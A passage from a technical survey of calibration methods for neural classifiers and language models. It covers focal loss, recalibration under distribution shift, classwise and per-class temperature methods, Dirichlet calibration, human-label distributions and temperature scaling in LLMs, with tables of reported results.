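A classifier could instead flag unfamiliar inputs and leave them to a person. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether focal loss helps with this. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with either house numbers from SVHN or CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. They used the entropy of each prediction to tell the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher-entropy prediction than a random familiar one. None of the networks in the table uses temperature scaling.

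| Unfamiliar data and network | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Label smoothing | Focal loss (γ = 3) | Focal loss (FLSD-53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 94.8 | 68.7 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 96.8 | 94.5 | 84.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 84.1 | 72.2 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 81.1 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 87.1 |

Focal loss had the highest score in every row, but its lead depended heavily on the network. With γ = 3 on SVHN, it beat cross-entropy by 35 points for the ResNet-110 and by 1.4 points for the wide ResNet. Label smoothing scored lower than cross-entropy in three of the four rows. Temperature scaling changed each network's score by at most about two points, because it alters the order of the examples only slightly.

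A classifier can be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs without being calibrated, and vice versa. The AUROC for detection by entropy depends only on how the inputs rank, so doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged, no matter how wrong the probabilities became. A classifier that gives every input the same probabilities can be calibrated, but it cannot detect which inputs are out of distribution.

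Calibration and detection can conflict. If a network still classifies noisy images correctly, it should stay confident about them, which lowers its detection score. The house numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so no confidence in any of those classes could be right. Mukhoti and colleagues' results therefore support focal loss as an aid to detection, but they do not show that its probabilities stay calibrated under shift.

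### Recalibrating without new labels

Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating the new class shares and predicting the classifier's new accuracy are equivalent problems, so a perfect solution to any one of them would solve the other two. We cannot tell from unlabelled data alone how often a classifier is right, so every method that recalibrates without new labels has to assume something about the shift.

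One approach is to distort the calibration images before fitting the correction. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) applies random distortions of varying strength, which lowered the average ECE over its shifted test sets for every network it tested. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how well the distortions resemble the shift that later occurs.

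Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested two versions of the idea. Both start with the clean calibration images and five copies with increasingly coarse pixels. The pooled version fits one temperature to all six sets together. The matched version uses unlabelled images from the new data:

1. Fit a separate temperature to each of the six sets.
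2. Measure the network's average confidence on the new images.
3. Use the temperature from the set on which the average confidence was closest to this.

About a hundred new images were enough for the second step, and the type of corruption made little difference.

They compared these methods with two that use importance weights, CPCS and TransCal. Both train a model to tell the old images from the new ones, use its output to weight each calibration image, and fit the temperature on the weighted set. The table gives the ECE in percent. ImageNet-V2 is a newer collection of photographs gathered to resemble ImageNet. The third column averages 12 shifts between picture styles, such as clip art and product photographs, and the last averages six models trained on computer-generated images and tested on real ones.

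| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet sketches | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.77 | 22.29 | 13.95 | 22.8 |
| Temperature fitted on clean images | 4.81 | 16.09 | 13.89 | 23.0 |
| CPCS | 5.29 | 38.79 | 13.89 | 22.3 |
| TransCal | 12.26 | 52.24 | 11.25 | 27.2 |
| Corrupted sets, pooled | 4.71 | 15.86 | 12.47 | 14.1 |
| Corrupted sets, matched | 4.44 | 10.71 | 14.32 | 17.2 |

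The weighted methods failed badly on the sketches, where TransCal more than doubled the uncorrected error. Salvador and colleagues attribute similar failures on corrupted images to poor estimates of the weights, caused by the large difference between the old and new data. If a model can tell nearly every sketch from a photograph, the few photographs that resemble sketches get almost all the weight, so the temperature depends almost entirely on them. On Office-Home, where the networks had already used unlabelled target images in training, TransCal had the lowest average error.

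Matching worked best on both ImageNet shifts but gave a slightly higher error than no correction on Office-Home. Matching assumes that a network with a given average confidence is about as accurate on the new images as on pixelated ones. If the network is wrong more often without becoming less confident, matching will give a temperature that is too low. Pooling beat the clean-data temperature in all four columns, though by very little on the ImageNet shifts. Even the best method left errors above 10% in three of the columns.

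*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a loss for covariate shift and reports lower full, classwise and top-label calibration error on simulated data.

### Using a few new labels

Even a small labelled sample from the new distribution can improve a fitted temperature considerably. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about five percentage points. That is too large for fine adjustment but small enough to show that a network with an average confidence of 0.825 is badly overconfident.

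Histogram binning needs many more labels if the user refits every bin. For two-class problems with label shift, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) avoid this in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*. They fit the bins on plentiful data from the old distribution, use the new labels only to estimate the new class shares, and then correct every bin with the base-rate formula.

If the user has 200 labelled cases from the new population, refitting ten bins leaves 20 cases in each, so the bin whose value should fall from 0.72 to 0.22 gets a new value with a standard error of about 0.09. Using all 200 cases to estimate the overall share of positives gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. This leads to an error of about 0.04 in the bin's value if the original 0.72 was exact.

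Sun and colleagues prove that the advantage grows as the target becomes stricter. To bring the mean squared error of the probabilities below ε, their method needs a number of new labels proportional to 1/ε, while refitting from scratch needs a number proportional to 1/ε^(3/2). For a typical error of 0.05, ε is 0.0025, which gives 400 and 8,000 labels, ignoring constants. Their simulations agree with the theory, but both assume that only the class shares have changed. If the inputs within each class have also changed, adjusting for the new class shares cannot fully correct the stored bin values, and the user has to refit the bins.

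## Calibration of individual output categories

A calibration method can make confidence match accuracy on average across classes while leaving it wrong for every class. Suppose a classifier predicts "benign" and "malignant" equally often, always with confidence 0.8. Its benign predictions are correct 95% of the time and its malignant predictions 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the confidence is off by 0.15 for each class.

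A single temperature cannot lower the average NLL, which is already at its minimum of 0.500 when T = 1. Confidences of 0.95 for benign answers and 0.65 for malignant ones would lower it to 0.423, but they require separate temperatures of 0.47 and 2.24. The error also affects decisions, because a hospital that sends every case with confidence below 0.75 to a doctor would send none of these, even though more than a third of the malignant answers are wrong.

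### Calibration by predicted class

Gupta and Ramdas point out that a patient always learns the diagnosis together with its probability. Someone who hears "disease D, probability 0.6" wants to know how many people with that same result have D. Top-label calibration only fixes the share of correct answers among everyone with confidence 0.6, whatever their diagnosis. Gupta and Ramdas therefore require

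P(Y = c | predicted class c, confidence q) = q for every class c and every confidence q.

They call this condition top-label calibration, but Kumar and colleagues use that name for the weaker condition that ignores which class the network predicted. The name "calibration by predicted class" avoids the ambiguity. The error for this condition applies the ECE formula to each predicted class separately and weights the results by how often the network predicts each class. It is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, because gaps in opposite directions for different classes no longer cancel. This error is 0.15 in the example.

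A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 showed a milder version of the problem. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence (0.545) nearly matched accuracy. But within that bin, accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and 0.9 for another. Part of that spread is due to chance, because 92% of the 10,000 test images fell in the top bin, leaving roughly ten images per class in each of the others. The top bin gives firmer evidence, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one class that made up 8% of all predictions. Across four network designs, the calibration error by predicted class was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

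### How the four methods treat classes

A single temperature applies the same correction to every class, and the common classes largely determine it. Suppose a two-class network always has a confidence of 0.8. It predicts the common class 95% of the time, with 82% accuracy, and the rare class 5% of the time, with 50% accuracy. The fitted temperature raises every confidence to 0.804 to match the overall accuracy of 80.4%, so the network remains overconfident when it predicts the rare class. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports much worse miscalibration on CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have many more images than others. It notes that the common classes dominate the confidence ranges that contain most predictions.

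Histogram binning can correct each class separately, but rare classes have few positive examples from which to estimate the correction. A class that makes up 0.1% of 10,000 calibration examples has ten positives. Even if all ten fall in one bin, the estimated frequency has a relative standard error of about 32%, compared with 3% for a class with 1,000 positives in a bin.

Label smoothing uses the same α for every class, regardless of how common the class is or how much it resembles others. It also gives "dog" and "truck" the same target probability when the image shows a cat. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would be underconfident by 0.085 on a class it gets right 95% of the time, but by only 0.04 on a class it gets right half the time. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more on the easy class, although the hard class often has more overconfidence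 to remove.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty, which varies between classes. If the network typically gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on truck images and 0.5 on cat images, then at γ = 3 the cat images keep about 100 times as large a share of their cross-entropy gradient. The underconfidence that focal loss causes also depends on the true probability, so a single γ can offset overfitting in every class only if the amount of overfitting in each class happens to match that underconfidence. These points about smoothing and focal loss follow from their formulas, not from measurements on individual classes.

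### Measuring errors on rare classes

Classwise calibration error can look very small when there are many classes. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, found a classwise error of only 0.04% for an ImageNet network whose ordinary ECE was 3.6%. Each class is absent from 99.9% of the images, and the network correctly gives it a probability near zero in most of them, so these easy cases dominate the average. When Patel and colleagues counted only predictions in which a class's probability exceeded its base rate, the error rose to 4.9%.

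A network that has learned very little can also have a small ECE. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) trained networks on synthetic data with ten classes, the most common having 30 times as many examples as the rarest. Several losses gave a small ECE on a balanced test set, but average accuracy per class was about 16%, and the NLL and Brier score were close to those of a uniform guess.

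Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, treated each of 25 conditions in intensive-care patients as a separate yes-or-no question. Their main model, which they trained five times, combined health records with chest X-rays. Its ECE, averaged over the conditions, was 2.1%. When they calculated the error separately by class, the average was 49.2% for patients with the condition and 8.9% for those without it. They concluded that the ordinary ECE hides severe miscalibration in the rarer, positive class.

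The size of that difference is not evidence of miscalibration, because the calculation groups patients by their true condition, which is unknown at prediction time. For example, 7.08% of patients had gastrointestinal bleeding, so a forecast of 0.0708 for everyone would be perfectly calibrated. Its error would still be 92.9% on the patients with bleeding and 7.1% on the rest.

More generally, if confidence matches accuracy in a bin, the total error on its positive cases cancels the total error on its negative ones. For a calibrated model, the ratio of positive-class error to negative-class error therefore equals the ratio of negative to positive patients. The table compares this prediction with results from a model that used only health records. All figures except the ratios are percentages.

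| Condition | Patients affected | ECE | Error, positive | Error, negative | Measured ratio | Ratio if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 7.1 | 0.58 | 91.6 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Heart attack | 8.6 | 0.73 | 88.3 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 16.4 | 1.87 | 81.5 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Kidney failure | 32.3 | 1.62 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
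| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5 | 1.41 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The agreement suggests that the large positive-class errors mostly reflect low prevalence and weak separation of sick from healthy patients, which is a refinement problem. The results of the attempted remedies are consistent with this explanation. Temperature scaling barely changed the main model's average ECE, from 2.08% to 1.97%. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training lowered the positive-class error but raised the ECE to 4.88%.

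Lechuga López and colleagues also found that rejecting the least certain predictions lowered the average AUROC from 0.739 to 0.705. Whatever its cause, this drop is a problem for a hospital that relies on rejection.

Full calibration would rule out hidden errors in every class, but checking it is rarely practical. Rounding all probabilities to multiples of 0.1 still leaves 66 possible outputs for three classes, 92,378 for ten and about 43 trillion for a hundred. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) cites a proof that, under one natural measure, the number of samples needed to test for perfect calibration is exponential in the number of classes. The paper shows that a polynomial number is enough to calibrate a classifier under weaker measures, which give little weight to rare outputs. Most practical remedies instead aim for classwise calibration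 or calibration by predicted class.

### Binning by predicted class

Gupta and Ramdas adapt histogram binning to the second of these aims:

1. Group the calibration examples by the class that the network predicts.
2. Sort each group by confidence and cut it into bins of about k examples.
3. In each bin, store the share of predictions that are correct.

A new input gets the value stored for its predicted class and confidence, so the predicted class never changes. In the opening example, one bin per class would be enough. With 100 calibration examples for each answer, the stored values would be close to 0.95 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.05.

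The method fixes the number of examples per bin, k, so a rarely predicted class gets fewer bins. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the expected error by predicted class is at most about √(1/(2k)), which is 0.10 for k = 50 and 0.06 for k = 150. They recommend a k between 50 and 150. To fill a single bin of 50, a class that accounts for 1% of predictions needs a calibration set of 5,000 examples, and a class that accounts for 0.1% needs 50,000.

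They tested this on maps of forest cover with seven classes, the most common of which was about 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The random forest classifier was underconfident for every class it predicted, and its error was largest for the rare classes. Of the 40,671 calibration examples, only 183 belonged to the rarest class. With k = 100, that class got a single bin, and the error after correction was similar across classes. When every class got 50 bins instead, the error fell for the common classes but rose for the rare ones, the rarest of which had fewer than four examples per bin.

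Results on images were mixed. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average error by predicted class was 2.0% with this kind of binning and 2.2% with temperature scaling, while the largest error for any class and bin was 10.7% with binning and 30.5% with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, binning had the higher average error, 14.3% compared with 11.4%. That experiment used 15 bins per class, although 5,000 calibration images provide only about 50 per class, or about three per bin. Under the paper's rule, each class should have had one bin. The measured errors are also inflated for every method because the test set had only about 100 images per class.

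### Sharing bins between classes

Binning by predicted class corrects only the probability of the predicted class, but the probabilities of the other classes can matter too. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cancer-stage classifier that could be calibrated for its top prediction but give poor probabilities for rare transitional states, such as cells halfway between benign and malignant. Doctors could then miss signs of how a tumour is progressing.

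Binning every class separately would calibrate each class's probabilities, but it needs too much data. Patel and colleagues pool classes that are about equally common and fit one set of bins to all of them. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes share one set of bins, 1,000 calibration images provide 1,000 positive examples for fitting it.

In a pooled set for 100 classes, 99% of the examples are negative, so bins with equal counts mostly divide up cases in which the class is clearly absent. Their method, I-Max, instead places the bin edges to maximise the mutual information between bin and label, which is how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. This puts more edges where the label is in doubt. They do not renormalise the resulting probabilities, so these may not add to one.

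The table shows results for one ImageNet network. The classwise error counts only probabilities above a class's base rate. Accuracy, classwise error and ECE are in percent.

| Bins | Calibration images | Accuracy | Classwise error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 80.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| Equal width, separate | 25,000 | 78.5 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 1.52 |
| Equal width, shared | 1,000 | 80.1 | 15.3 | 2.8 | 1.27 |
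| I-Max, separate | 25,000 | 80.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| I-Max, shared | 1,000 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.79 |

With I-Max, shared bins beat separate bins on every calibration measure, despite using a twenty-fifth of the images. The choice of bin edges mattered as much as sharing, since equal-width bins had a large classwise error whether they were shared or separate. The table omits equal-count bins because they reduced accuracy to below 8%.

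Shared bins cannot correct errors that differ between the pooled classes. In the opening example, they would combine benign answers that are right 95% of the time with malignant ones that are right 65% of the time, and output 0.80 for both. Pooling works when classes err in similar ways, or when a class has so few examples that the sampling noise from separate bins would outweigh the bias from pooling.

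On SVHN, where each digit's share ranges from 6% to 19%, Patel and colleagues pooled only digits with similar shares. The classwise error fell from 3.6% to 2.5%, compared with 3.3% for temperature scaling. It fell to 1.6% when they set each bin's output to the average temperature-scaled probability instead of the observed frequency. This is the same idea as scaling-binning, and it used only 1,000 calibration images.

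### Dirichlet calibration

A parametric correction can treat classes differently without dividing the data among bins. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, propose Dirichlet calibration, which takes the network's probabilities q and outputs

softmax(W log q + b),

where W is a matrix and b a vector with one entry per class. The form follows from Bayes' theorem if the probability vectors within each true class follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add to one. The method does not need that assumption to hold exactly. The entries of b make a class more or less likely overall, and the off-diagonal entries of W let a high probability for one class change the probability of another. Setting W to the identity matrix divided by T and b to zero gives temperature scaling.

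With two classes, a slope and a shift can correct the opening example. Multiplying the log-odds of "benign" by 1.285 and adding 1.163 raises the benign probability from 0.80 to 0.95 when the classifier predicts "benign". When it predicts "malignant", the benign probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35, which leaves 0.65 for "malignant". The shift can also change predictions near the boundary. For example, a case with a benign probability of 0.30 would get 0.52, changing the prediction from "malignant" to "benign".

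The method has as many parameters as matrix scaling, 10,100 for 100 classes. Kull and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 calibration images by minimising the NLL plus penalties on b and the off-diagonal entries of W, leaving each class's own weight unpenalised. Structured matrix scaling later used a similar approach on logits.

One test compared the calibration error on the real labels with the error on 10,000 sets of artificial labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. For a temperature-scaled wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 170 of the artificial sets had a higher ordinary ECE than the real labels, so the test did not reject calibration at the 1% level. It did reject calibration when classwise error was used, with a p-value below 0.0001. The remaining errors went in opposite directions for different classes. After Dirichlet calibration, the p-value was 0.016.

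The next table compares the two methods on six of their 14 networks. Each group shows the results for no correction, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration. The classwise errors must be sums over the classes, because an average over 100 classes could not exceed 0.02.

| Data and network | Classwise error, summed | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.198 / 0.171 / 0.059 | 0.823 / 0.800 / 0.744 |
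| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.095 / 0.048 / 0.029 | 0.382 / 0.191 / 0.182 |
| SVHN, convolutional network | 0.159 / 0.038 / 0.026 | 0.205 / 0.151 / 0.138 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.416 / 0.201 / 0.186 | 1.694 / 1.092 / 1.096 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.470 / 0.187 / 0.186 | 2.017 / 1.057 / 1.059 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 0.424 / 0.227 / 0.240 | 1.641 / 0.942 / 0.961 |

Dirichlet calibration had lower classwise error than temperature scaling for 11 of the 14 networks, but higher NLL for five of the six CIFAR-100 networks. It did better on classical models such as naive Bayes and logistic regression. Over 231 combinations of dataset and model, its average rank on NLL was 2.25, the best of the seven options, compared with 4.61 for temperature scaling.

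The penalties are essential when there are many classes. When Kull and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on all the weights, the summed classwise error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110 was 0.359, compared with 0.201 for temperature scaling. This may help explain why, in Gupta and Ramdas's CIFAR-100 tests, the method raised a ResNet-50's error by predicted class from 11.8% to 32.2%.

### Temperatures and smoothing factors for each class

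A simpler option is to fit one temperature for each predicted class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) chooses each temperature so that the average confidence of predictions of that class equals their accuracy. In the opening example, this gives the required temperatures of 0.47 and 2.24. All the logits of an input share one temperature, so the predicted class stays the same.

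Fitting a separate temperature for each class requires enough predictions of that class to estimate their accuracy. If the network predicts a class ten times in the calibration set, and its predictions of that class have a true accuracy of 90%, there is a 35% chance that all ten are right, in which case the fitted temperature goes to zero. *Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) similarly warns that temperatures for rare classes generalise poorly.

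Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, avoid this by using class frequencies from the training data. They argue that networks trained on imbalanced data are most overconfident in the common classes, so predictions for those classes need more softening. They fit one temperature T as usual and then give class k the temperature T + 0.1fₖ, where fₖ is its frequency divided by that of the most common class. For label smoothing, they replace the smoothing factor α with α + 0.01fₖ. Neither rule requires more calibration data than the ordinary method.

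They tested both on CIFAR-100-LT with a ResNet-18. When the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest (an imbalance of 100), the single temperature was 2.01 and the highest class temperature was 2.11. All errors are in percent.

| Method | ECE, imbalance 10 | ECE, imbalance 100 | Classwise error, imbalance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.0 | 32.8 | 0.82 |
| One temperature | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.47 |
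| Temperature by class frequency | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Uniform smoothing | 9.2 | 4.5 | not reported |
| Smoothing by class frequency | 7.8 | 3.8 | not reported |

The uniform methods achieved most of the improvement. Adjusting the temperatures lowered the ECE a little further but hardly changed the classwise error, so this result is weak evidence that the rule fixes individual classes. The rule also has a technical flaw. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the original probabilities unchanged but changes the corrected ones, because the rule divides each logit by its own class's temperature.

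### Calibration to human judgements

All of these corrections treat one label per example as the truth, but people often disagree about the right label. Suppose 60% of annotators think one sentence follows from another, 30% judge the pair neutral and 10% see a contradiction. A dataset that records only the majority vote would label the pair "follows" and discard the other two answers.

If a network gives many such pairs the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the majority label always matches its top answer. Fitting a temperature on these labels would push the confidence towards 1, further from the human 0.60, and the other two probabilities towards 0. Fitting on the full human distribution gives T ≈ 1.80 and probabilities of about (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). These are much closer to the human distribution but don't match it exactly, because a temperature cannot raise "neutral" without also raising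 "contradiction".

Dogah measured this effect on two datasets in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (July 2026). CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Dogah tested three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three language models on both the SNLI and MNLI pairs, for a total of nine configurations with three training runs each.

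Dogah fitted two temperatures for each configuration. The first minimised the NLL on single labels, and the second minimised the Brier score against the human distributions on half of the test data. The gap is the difference between the two temperatures' Brier scores against the human distributions on the other half.

| Data | Gap in Brier score, by model size (small / medium / large) |
|---|---|
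| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 / 0.003 / 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI | 0.045 / 0.050 / 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, from MNLI | 0.134 / 0.119 / 0.074 |

The gap was positive in all nine configurations, averaging 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. The temperature fitted on human distributions was 2.2 to 3.5 times the ordinary one for language and about 1.3 times for images. Isotonic regression gave similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

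The type of label explains only part of the gap. The two temperatures were also fitted on different examples and with different losses, and the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI are unusually ambiguous. On the MNLI pairs, where the gaps were largest, the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time. For these pairs, the temperature fitted on human distributions also lowered the ECE against majority labels, for example from 24.1% to 4.1% for the smallest model. The ordinary temperature was therefore too low for these harder examples even when measured against majority labels, which suggests distribution shift. Without the MNLI pairs, the average language gap falls to 0.049, which is still far larger than the gap for images.

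Dogah recommends collecting repeated annotations and fitting the correction to their distribution. If that is too expensive, using one randomly chosen annotator's label per example is better than using a majority vote. The expected cross-entropy is the same as with the full distribution of judgements, although the fitted temperature will be noisier.

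## Language models and classifiers built from them

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma 2), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Temperature scaling and label smoothing apply as they do to any other classifier. But people compute several different probabilities from the same logits, and a correction that calibrates one can leave another miscalibrated.

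### Three probabilities from one set of logits

Next-token calibration concerns the text itself. Among all tokens that get a probability of 0.3, 30% should come next.

For a multiple-choice question, testers usually keep only the logits of the option letters and apply softmax to those. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10, and "C" and "D" 0.05 each, with the other 0.50 spread over other ways to begin a reply. Softmax over the four letters then gives "A" 0.60. If the model is calibrated, answers given 0.60 are right about 60% of the time, which is a different requirement from matching how often a word comes next in a text.

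The third probability comes from classifiers built from a language model. A content-moderation model, for example, replies "safe" or "unsafe", and a softmax over the logits of those two words gives its confidence in that answer.

Calibration is harder for free-form answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out that a model would split the probability of one answer between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They therefore show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "True".

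### Temperature in text generation

Most people know temperature as a setting that controls how much generated text varies. Users choose this setting by hand instead of fitting it to labeled data, so a sampling temperature of 0.7 is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. Software can use separate temperatures for sampling and for computing confidence. If it uses the same setting for both, any change to the sampling temperature undoes the fitted calibration.

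*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) avoids this with Venn-Abers prediction, a form of Venn calibration that uses isotonic regression instead of fixed bins. With two possible answers, changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the cases by predicted probability, and isotonic regression depends only on that order. The result is therefore the same at any temperature, provided that the calibration cases and the new case use the same one.

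Users often raise the temperature to get more varied text. This always increases the entropy of a single token, but not necessarily that of a whole text. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, and 0 with probability 0.99 if the first was 0.

At T = 0.1, 60% of texts start with 1, and their second token is split 60 to 40. At T = 0.5, only 52% of texts start with 1, and the rest have a nearly certain second token. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore lowers the entropy of the whole text from 1.077 to 1.053.

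Applying the temperature to the probabilities of complete texts would prevent this, but it requires a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Language models therefore apply the temperature one token at a time. The reversal in the example is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real models.

### After training on human preferences

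Developers usually train a language model further on human preferences. A reward model learns which replies people prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes high-reward replies more likely. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters before and after such training. Before this training, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

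After preference training, the models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. One would expect this if the training had mainly enlarged all the logits by a similar factor. If training sharpens some answers more than others, no single temperature can correct them all. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause this kind of uneven miscalibration.

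Later models need very different temperatures. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted 47.9 on medical exam questions, for a model that was trained with reinforcement learning to answer correctly and that states its confidence as a number. This temperature lowers a stated 0.99 to 0.52 and a stated 1.0 to 0.62.

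The size of that temperature depends partly on the number the researchers had to substitute for a stated confidence of 1.0, which has infinite log-odds. They apparently used about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of the cases by confidence unchanged, so it doesn't help determine which questions the model should leave unanswered.

The confidence a model expresses in words is a separate issue. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models were more likely to produce confident phrases than hedged ones, even at the highest temperature. A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, confident phrases 0.8 and hedged phrases −1.9, so training on such rewards would discourage hedging.

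*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) replaces the fixed temperature with further training. One objective raises entropy to reduce overconfidence, while another keeps the model good at its task.

### Predicting a temperature for a new task

People use language models on many tasks for which nobody has labelled a calibration set. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, therefore predict a temperature from unlabelled questions:

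1. Run each question through the language model and keep the internal features from which it computes its logits.
2. Use a small neural network to turn each question's features into a positive number.
3. Average these numbers over all the questions to get one temperature for the task.

They train the small network on other tasks that have labels. Training minimises the NLL of each task's labels at the network's average temperature for that task, plus a mild penalty that favours temperatures near 1. For free-form answers, they ask the language model whether its answer is correct and calibrate the probability of "Yes".

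They tested each task with a network trained on other tasks. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MRQA has six test sets with free-form answers. From BIG-bench, they used 23 varied multiple-choice tasks. The table gives the average ECE in percent. The last column gives the result for a temperature fitted on labels from the test task itself, which the other methods do not use.

| Model and benchmark | No correction | One temperature from other tasks | Predicted temperature | Temperature fitted on the task |
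|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 |

For LLaMA-2-Chat, a shared temperature taken from other tasks removed most of the calibration error that any temperature could remove, and the predicted temperature gave no further improvement on BIG-bench. The predicted temperature helped most for FLAN-T5-XL on BIG-bench, where it gave a lower ECE than the shared temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks.

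The predictor also transferred between models and benchmarks. Temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and a predictor trained on BIG-bench improved calibration on MMLU, and vice versa. Giving each question its own predicted temperature worked slightly worse than using the average for the task.

A user who can label a few examples may not need the method. On MMLU, Shen and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on labelled questions did worse than the predicted one only when they used fewer than about thirty questions.

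### A temperature for each token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for every token. They argue that a temperature fitted on running text mostly reflects ordinary words, while the few tokens that carry a fact or an answer matter more. A single layer added to the language model reads the preceding text and outputs the temperature for the next token. They trained it on Alpaca GPT-4, a general set of instructions and replies, and tested it on unrelated questions.

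When the language model's top token is correct, the training loss is the usual cross-entropy with weight 1 − α. When it is wrong, the target is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with weight α. Suppose the top token is right in a fraction *a* of similar contexts. If the layer could set the probabilities freely, the best confidence at α = 0.5 would be almost exactly *a*. At α = 0.6, it would be 0.40 for *a* = 0.50, so the model would become underconfident. This fits the choice of α = 0.5. A value of 0.6 gave a lower ECE on MMLU but began to do worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

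The next table gives the ECE in percent for two models after preference training. Scaling-binning, Kumar and colleagues' method, fits a curve and then bins its values. Xie and colleagues fitted every correction on the same general instructions. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer wrongly.

| Model and test | No correction | One temperature | Scaling-binning | Temperature per token |
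|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 22.2 | 6.9 |
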